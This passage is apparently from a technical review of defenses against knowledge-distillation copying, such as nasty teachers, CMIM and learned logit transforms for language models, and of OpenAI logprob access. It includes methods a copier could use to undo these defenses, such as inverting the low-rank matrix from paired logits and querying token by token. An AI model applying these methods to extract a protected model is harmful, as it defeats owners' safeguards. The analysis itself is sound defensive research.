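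Ullah and Khojasteh propose, as a minimum standard, that a defense should remove more than one point of the copier's accuracy for each point the teacher loses. Otherwise, it is no better than deploying a worse model. The original nasty teachers easily meet this standard when the copier keeps using the standard distillation loss. They do much worse when the copier trains on the labels alone, because the copier then loses only the gain it would have had from an ordinary teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, the nasty ResNeXt-29 lost 2.60 points of accuracy, while the gains that copiers missed by training on labels alone were 2.13 points for ShuffleNetV2, 2.62 for MobileNetV2 and 3.65 for ResNet-18.

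CMIM improved the accuracy of all five networks in the table, which Ye and colleagues attribute to concentrated outputs making the classes easier to tell apart. However, the largest gain, 0.91 points for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, is doubtful. This table lists 78.72% with CMIM and 77.81% with ordinary training, but another table in the same paper lists 77.93% and 77.81%, a gain of only 0.12 points. The paper does not explain the difference.

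In the second table, all ten networks tested on CIFAR-100 gain accuracy, by a median of 0.26 points. (The text gives the largest gain as 1.15 points, but SqueezeNet gains 1.32.) Ye and colleagues considered only weights for the CMI penalty that maintained or improved accuracy, so losses were unlikely to appear in the table. Ten gains out of ten would be stronger evidence if they had fixed the weight beforehand. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 rose from 76.15% to 76.40%. The evidence that CMIM does not reduce accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it improves it.

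### Confidence

Ye and colleagues also measured ECE for four versions of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. It was 9.42% with ordinary training, 11.24% with CMIM, 16.47% for the nasty teacher and 21.48% with label smoothing. CMIM's ECE was 1.82 points, or about a fifth, higher than ordinary training's, although they describe the two as on par. The nasty teacher raised it by much more, 7.05 points.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that differences in classification error usually affect the cost of decisions more than differences in ECE. A customer might therefore accept CMIM's higher ECE for a 0.91-point gain in accuracy, but a 0.12-point gain seems much less worthwhile.

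Ye and colleagues' result for their label-smoothed teacher is hard to reconcile with other work. Müller and colleagues used a different ResNet with the same smoothing strength, 0.05, and measured a fall in ECE from 15.0% to 2.4% on CIFAR-100. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports a drop from 9.89% to 6.73% on the same dataset. Its figure for ordinary training is close to Ye and colleagues' 9.42%, so only the results for smoothing clearly disagree.

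Label smoothing encourages lower confidence on all samples, as *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) explains, so it can worsen calibration by making a network underconfident. But if underconfidence alone produced the ECE of 21.48% at 78.45% accuracy, the average confidence would be only 57%, which is surprisingly low for a network trained towards a target of about 95%. The measurement may also be flawed. The table's caption refers to "three projected probability clusters", which would mean the outputs were reduced to three classes, although the wording may be left over from a figure. Until someone repeats the measurement, it is weak evidence that CMIM is better calibrated than label smoothing.

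There seems to be no published ECE for the Stingy Teacher, the semantic nasty teacher, the Adversarial Sparse Teacher or the Safe Distillation Box, and Ye and colleagues give none for MAD, APGP or reverse sigmoid perturbation. The Stingy Teacher's ECE would be easy to compute from an ordinary network's outputs. If the dropped classes hold 1% of the probability, rescaling raises a confidence of 0.87 to about 0.879, so an overconfident network would become slightly more overconfident.

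A low ECE doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) tested a training method on CIFAR-100 with label noise. At a noise rate of 40%, the method lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 15.96% to 9.66%, but accuracy fell from 61.01% to 56.95% and log loss (−ln of the probability given to the true class) rose from 1.71 to 1.92 nats.

### What a zero costs

Log loss shows the damage from truncation more clearly than ECE does. Suppose an ordinary classifier returns (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) and the third class is the true one. The loss is −ln 0.03, or about 3.5 nats. A Stingy Teacher that keeps two classes returns (0.9375, 0.0625, 0, 0), so the loss is infinite, and so is the average over any test set that includes this image.

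A customer can avoid an infinite log loss by mixing a little uniform probability into every output. With 100 classes and a 1% uniform share, a dropped class gets a probability of 0.0001, and the loss is about 9.2 nats when that class is the true one. If this happens for one image in a hundred, it adds about 0.09 nats to the average loss. But someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom still can't tell a 3% risk from a negligible one, because both now have the same probability.

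The infinite loss depends on setting the dropped logits to minus infinity, as Ma and colleagues do on their poster. In their workshop abstract they describe "zeroing out" the values, but setting the logits themselves to zero would give positive probabilities and finite losses.

Nasty and CMIM teachers are not designed to produce exact zeros, so they avoid this problem. Ye and colleagues do not report log loss for either, although it would reveal damage that ECE misses in the small probabilities.

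### Ranking, thresholds and combined models

An app that shows the top five predictions loses nothing with a Stingy Teacher that keeps ten of 100 classes, because the kept classes stay in the same order. With only ten classes, keeping a tenth of them leaves only the top label. A nasty teacher's second prediction may be unrelated to the image. CMIM pushes the second prediction toward the class that usually ranks second for images with the same label, even if a particular image looks more like something else.

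A user who sets a confidence threshold needs correct predictions to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Good calibration does not ensure this. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct predictions.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing consistently makes filtering predictions by confidence less effective. Smoothing lowers the top logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which makes right and wrong predictions harder to separate. CMIM might have a similar effect, because its penalty favors giving easy and hard images of a class the same output, including the same confidence. Nobody seems to have tested this.

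Truncation can also cause trouble for users who combine classifiers. Averaging two models' probabilities still works, but some methods multiply them, so a zero from one model rules out a class whatever the other returns. Suppose a second model gives (0.004, 0.003, 0.99, 0.003) for the image in the example above. Multiplying these by the original output and rescaling gives the third class a probability of about 0.89. With the truncated output, the third class gets zero and the first gets about 0.95. The same problem arises when a customer multiplies the probabilities by new class frequencies, for example because a mushroom that was rare in the training data is common in the local forest.

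### Would recalibration help the copier?

Owners can often correct a classifier's confidence after training. The usual method, temperature scaling, finds the single temperature that gives the lowest log loss on separate labeled images, then applies it to every output. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, note that comparing networks without this step may be unfair.

Scaling can change which network is better calibrated. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, it lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.89% to 5.56% for the ordinary network, but only from 6.73% to 6.52% for the one trained with label smoothing. In tests on distorted ImageNet pictures, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also found that training without smoothing worked best after scaling. Ye and colleagues give no ECE after scaling, so CMIM's disadvantage could shrink or grow.

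Wang and Zhang found that stronger weight decay, a common regularizer, raised the ECE that remained after scaling. Their experiments link this to the last layers of the network discarding too much information about the input. CMIM compresses outputs instead of hidden features, but it might have a similar effect on calibration.

An owner who applies temperature scaling gives a copier almost no new information, because the copier can already apply any temperature to the published probabilities. At most, a softer output preserves small differences that rounding would hide. CMIM's penalty also covers the temperatures an owner is likely to choose, since an upper limit of β = 2 includes every temperature above 0.5. But scaling cannot restore the probabilities a Stingy Teacher deleted or the class order a nasty teacher scrambled.

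More thorough repairs to a protected model's confidence help the copier. The owner of a Stingy Teacher could restore the original confidence by not rescaling the remaining probabilities, but this would reveal the total probability of the dropped classes, which a copier needs for the corrections that Anshumann and colleagues discuss.

Correcting the whole distribution would reveal even more to someone copying the model. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) treats distillation as a calibration problem. Before the student sees the teacher's output for an image, that output must be as uncertain as the image's difficulty warrants, with enough probability on classes related to the true one and very little on clearly incompatible ones. An honest user would want much the same from a corrected output, so any full distribution accurate enough for that user is also a good soft label. The owner can instead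 publish only a calibrated confidence and hide the rest of the distribution.

### Training time and scale

The Stingy Teacher needs no training and only has to find the largest scores for each query. A nasty teacher needs an ordinary trained network and then a second full training run, during which the ordinary network also processes every image.

On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, CMIM training on CIFAR-100 took 5 hours 13 minutes for one network and 3 hours 25 minutes for another. Ye and colleagues describe this as slightly longer than ordinary training. Trying four weights for the CMI penalty requires four training runs, which would take about 21 hours for the slower network.

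Most of the extra time is spent running sample images from every class through the network to estimate the class means. A training step takes roughly three times as long as running the same images through the network without computing gradients. With 100 classes and batches of 128 images, one sample image per class therefore adds about a quarter to the time per step. Eight per class, as Yang and colleagues used in 2023, would triple it. A training time only "slightly longer" thus suggests a very small sample or less frequent updates than the published algorithm describes.

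Increasing the number of powers costs little, because the power transform acts only on the final probabilities. (Ye and colleagues explain this by claiming that different powers do not change the gradients, which can't be right, since penalizing several powers would then be pointless.)

Ye and colleagues also claim that only CMIM and the Stingy Teacher scale to datasets as large as ImageNet. It is plausible that MAD does not, because it has to search for a new change to every output. The claim is hard to believe for reverse sigmoid perturbation, which applies a fixed formula, or for the nasty teacher, whose second training run should take only about a third longer than an ordinary one. They give no running times for these defenses.

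CMIM's training overhead grows with the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and batches of 256, even one sample image per class would more than double the computation in each training step. The ImageNet results show that an owner can train a CMIM teacher at that scale, but the paper doesn't report how long it took.

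## The same idea applied to language-model token probabilities (2026)

A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. CMIM needs sample inputs from every class, which is infeasible for Qwen2.5, a family of open models with about 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

The reasoning behind CMIM also applies to language models. "Paris" can follow both "the Eiffel Tower is in" and "she took the night train to". A student trained on the text already gets "Paris" as the next token. The teacher's probabilities add a ranking of the alternatives, in which "Vienna" should be much higher after the night train than after the Eiffel Tower. In a February 2026 paper, revised in April, Fang and colleagues proposed a way to remove this contextual information from the logits that a service returns.

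### A matrix between the model and its users

Fang and colleagues leave the teacher's weights alone. They multiply its logit vector z by a learned matrix M, and the softmax then runs on the result:

z′ = Mz, with M = E + AB

E is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. For Qwen2.5, a full matrix would have about 23 billion entries, three times the number of weights in the 7-billion-parameter teacher. Fang and colleagues therefore learn only A, which has 32 columns, and B, which has 32 rows. Together they add about 0.1% to the model's size. B starts at zero, so the protected teacher is initially identical to the original.

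The last layer of a language model is usually also a matrix, W, which computes the logits z = Wh from an internal vector h. The protected logits are therefore (MW)h, so the defense is equivalent to retraining the last layer in a restricted way. Unlike the Stingy Teacher, the defense can change the top prediction, and it does change the wording of the teacher's answers.

### What stands in for CMI

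Fang and colleagues want to minimize I(X; Z | Y), where X is the text so far, Y is the true next token and Z is the logit vector. They don't compute it, because the distribution of text is too complex. Instead, they split it with the same identity that Zhuang and colleagues used for classifiers:

I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

The subtracted term should stay high. Ordinary cross-entropy can be used in its place, because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known.

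The other term, what the logits reveal about the text, has no such convenient bound. Fang and colleagues replace it with an effect on a surrogate student, a smaller model that the owner picks as a stand-in for the copier's. They compute the gradient g that the surrogate would get from the original logits and the gradient g′ that it would get from the transformed ones. The matrix then trains on

H(Y, softmax(Mz)) + λ · cos(g, g′)

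where λ = 1. Lowering the cosine turns g′ away from g. To keep the computation manageable, they compare gradients in only one layer of the surrogate, the second to last.

During training, the cosine stays near 1 for about 300 steps, then drops and settles around −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees. A student following g′ would mostly move sideways and slightly backwards. However, the algorithm updates only A and B, so it measures this angle on a fixed surrogate. The angle may change for a real student, whose weights change with every step.

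In practice, this method is closer to MAD, which also targets the student's gradient, than to CMIM. Unlike MAD, it applies one learned matrix to every output.

### Results on three datasets

The teachers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each teacher's surrogate was a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The students were three smaller Qwen2.5 models and two smaller Llama 3.2 models. The students trained on GSM8K (grade-school math problems with worked solutions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and, for Qwen only, the harder problems of MATH.

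Each student learned from the correct text and the teacher's logits, weighted equally, using one of four distillation losses. These were the standard KL divergence, MiniLLM's reversed divergence KL(q ‖ p), and the more flexible divergences of AlphaNet and ABKD.

The Qwen teacher's scores fell from 80.89% to 79.83% on GSM8K, from 73.85% to 72.84% on MMLU and from 53.8% to 50.4% on MATH. The Llama teacher's scores fell by 1.51 points on GSM8K and 1.21 on MMLU.

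The largest drop for a student was on GSM8K, where the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 62.93% with AlphaNet and the original teacher but 50.95% with the protected one. This result depends heavily on the choice of AlphaNet, since the same student still reached 58.53% with the standard loss. Because a copier can try all four losses and keep the best student, the table compares the best results for each Qwen student (in percent).

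| Dataset | Student | Labels alone | Best with original teacher | Best with protected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3B | 68.39 | 74.07 | 71.65 |
| | 1.5B | 58.83 | 63.76 | 58.53 |
| | 0.5B | 36.54 | 41.24 | 37.68 |
| MMLU | 3B | 59.85 | 61.22 | 59.44 |
| | 1.5B | 52.62 | 55.29 | 53.95 |
| | 0.5B | 44.99 | 46.51 | 45.10 |
| MATH | 3B | 49.40 | 52.60 | 46.60 |
| | 1.5B | 31.80 | 34.40 | 29.60 |
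| | 0.5B | 20.80 | 25.80 | 19.80 |

In four of the nine rows, the student still does better with the protected teacher than with labels alone. Two of those leads could be chance, but the 3B student on GSM8K gains 3.26 points and comes out ahead with all four loss functions. Under a loose reading of Yang and Ye's definition, the protected teacher is distillable for that student, although Fang and colleagues have no label-smoothed baseline, which would be needed to settle this.

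On MATH, the defense works for all three students but lowers the teacher's score by 3.4 points. A copier who trains on labels instead scores 3.2, 2.6 and 5.0 points lower than one who copies the undefended teacher. Ullah and Khojasteh's minimum standard is that a defense should lower the copier's score more than the teacher's, and only the result for the smallest student meets it.

On GSM8K, distilling from the original teacher improved the larger Llama student by at most 1.29 points over training on labels alone and the smaller one by at most 0.38, so a defense had little benefit to remove.

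The "labels alone" baseline on MMLU is stronger than its name suggests. MMLU has no worked solutions, so Fang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write them and kept those with correct answers. The Qwen students in this baseline therefore learned from text their teacher had written.

### Students unlike the surrogate

An owner can't know which student a copier will train, so the defense has to work on models other than the surrogates. It did, but less well. On GSM8K, the protected teacher lowered the students' accuracy by an average of 8.79 points when they were surrogates and 4.52 points when they were other models. On MATH, the averages were 6.55 and 5.55 points.

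These students all come from the same model family as their surrogate, because the distillation losses need teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. A copier who starts from a different family and translates between the vocabularies might suffer less, but nobody has tested this.

Fang and colleagues did not adapt any student's training to the defense. They tuned the settings for the original teacher and reused them with the protected one. For one student, they varied the weight of the teacher's term in the loss, and they report that the defense worked across the range. But at a weight of zero the student trains only on the labels, so a copier who checks accuracy on a few held-out problems can avoid doing much worse than label-only training.

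Such a copier would very likely notice the damage. In one example, a student of the protected teacher correctly prices three kinds of pastry at $204, $160 and $330, adds them up to $794 instead of $694, and then prints "794" over and over.

### What the theorem proves

Fang and colleagues prove that the matrix cannot raise I(X; Z | Y). The proof needs only the fact that Z′ is computed from Z. Someone who has both vectors knows no more about the text than someone who has Z alone, so

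I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z′ | Y) + I(X; Z | Z′, Y)

and the last term is never negative. The same holds for any function of the logits, including useless ones.

The last term is zero whenever the matrix is invertible, because Z can then be recovered from Z′. For example, a matrix that swapped the logits of "Vienna" and "carrot" at every position would badly mislead a student, but it would remove no information, because swapping them again restores the original.

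The trained matrix E + AB is almost certainly invertible as well. It fails to be invertible only if the 32 × 32 matrix BA has an eigenvalue of exactly −1, which training is very unlikely to produce. So the defense very probably leaves I(X; Z | Y) unchanged and, by the same argument, I(X; Z) and I(Z; Y) too.

The measure also differs from the CMI used for the image classifiers, which is the information in one class drawn at random from the output. Here CMI is the information in the whole logit vector, which is far larger and doesn't depend on how easily a student can use that information. The theorem would not hold for the classifiers' measure, because dividing all logits by 4 is a matrix transformation, and it raised that CMI from 0.0004 to 0.008 nats in the earlier three-class example.

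All of the protection must therefore come from the trained objective. Fang and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous proof connecting the gradient term to I(X; Z), and no such proof is possible with an invertible matrix. Some students of the protected teacher do worse than students trained on labels alone, which they take as further support for their theory. This result more likely counts against the theory, because students fall well below that baseline when a teacher's outputs are misleading, not when they are merely uninformative.

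### Could a student undo the transformation?

Anyone who has A and B can reverse the matrix exactly:

M⁻¹ = E − A(E + BA)⁻¹B

The identity inside the brackets is only 32 × 32, so the calculation takes little compute. A copier doesn't have A and B, but could do without them given a few examples of the original logits. The change at any position is z′ − z = A(Bz), which is a linear combination of the 32 columns of A, so in general 32 positions with both the original and the transformed logits are enough to find every direction in which the matrix can move a logit vector. (Probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant, which adds one more direction.) The student can then match the teacher's logits in all the other directions, which the defense leaves unchanged.

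Such pairs might exist if the owner adds the matrix to a service that is already running, because customers may have saved its earlier outputs. The owner can avoid this by using the matrix from the day the service launches.

Without any pairs, the problem is much harder. A copier could train a matrix on a similar public model, but would probably get the wrong directions, because the owner's 32 directions are practically the random ones drawn at the start, and another run would draw others. The entries of A start as random numbers of typical size 1. On GSM8K, training takes about 1,170 steps with a learning rate of at most 5 · 10⁻⁷, and the optimizer moves each entry by roughly the learning rate per step, so the entries change by less than about 0.001.

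A more promising attack would train a correction together with the student, much as Markov distillation does for classifiers, and use the true tokens to judge the correction. It is an open question whether this would work against 32 unknown directions among 152,000 tokens.

### A teacher that can be made easier or harder to copy

In April 2026, Zhan and colleagues proposed a method that retrains the language model itself and works in both directions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The objective is

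task reward − β · D(new teacher ‖ original teacher) + η · D(new teacher ‖ reference model)

where D is the KL divergence and the reference model is a small model that stands in for the student. A negative η rewards the teacher for writing text that the small model also finds likely, which should make it easier to learn from. A positive η rewards the opposite.

The table shows percent accuracy on one level of BigMath, a collection of math problems. The ordinary distillation result comes from the better of the two losses that Zhan and colleagues tried.

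| | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Teacher made easier to copy | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| Teacher made harder to copy | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| Student before distillation | 52.6 | 41.3 |
| Student of the original teacher | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Student of the easier teacher | 61.5 | 52.3 |
| Student of the harder teacher | 21.5 | 16.5 |

Both new teachers beat the original because their training also rewards correct answers, so some of the better student's gain may come from having a better teacher. The other student's performance collapses, which would alert any copier, as it would with the nasty teacher. The copier could then keep the model from before distillation, which could already solve many of the problems. Zhan and colleagues did not test a copier who changes methods in response.

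Zhan and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to a wider gap between teacher and student. This explanation is less convincing than the evidence for the collapse itself, because for Qwen the average divergence per token on these problems was 0.208 with the original teacher and 0.207 with the harder one. However, the share of problems on which the teacher favored one of the student's wrong solutions over a correct one rose from 36.3% with the original teacher to 46.3% with the harder one.

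Honest users would notice the change too. In one sample, the harder Qwen teacher calculates that a farmer earns $18 from her eggs, then writes several paragraphs about false steps that might "confuse the model" before it gives the right answer. The training took 141.5 hours on H100 graphics processors, compared with 196.8 hours for one student trained with the more compute-intensive distillation loss.

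### Who can see token probabilities

A defense of logits matters only if customers can see the logits. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its programming interface, lists log probabilities as data that a customer can request. Each token of the answer then comes with its log probability and up to 20 of the most likely alternatives.

Not every model provides token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 returns them only when its reasoning effort is set to "none". Requesting them at any other setting causes an error, as does requesting them from the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano. A copier who wants probabilities from GPT-5.2 therefore has to do without its reasoning.

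Customers have sometimes received less than the documentation promises. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user who tested several models found that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when asked for two or more. A later post reports that requests for 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user successfully requested 20 alternatives from the older GPT-4.1 nano.

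OpenAI's sample response for GPT-6 Astra has an empty list of log probabilities, which doesn't settle whether the model would return them on request. Other providers may have different rules. LangChain, a library for building on language models, has a setting for the number of alternatives from Google's models, which suggests that Google offers them in some form.

Twenty alternatives are far fewer than the 152,000 logits per position that Fang and colleagues gave their students. Training on only the top few also brings back the bias of truncated outputs. Fang and colleagues did not test how much their matrix adds when the service already withholds nearly all the logits. Returning only a short list also protects the matrix, because finding its 32 directions requires complete logit vectors.

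In many of the best current distillation methods, the teacher scores every token of an answer the student wrote, but OpenAI's option returns probabilities only for text its own model wrote. A copier could work around this by submitting the student's answer one token at a time and reading the alternatives for the next position. A 500-token answer would take 500 queries, and the student's token may still not be among the 20 alternatives returned.
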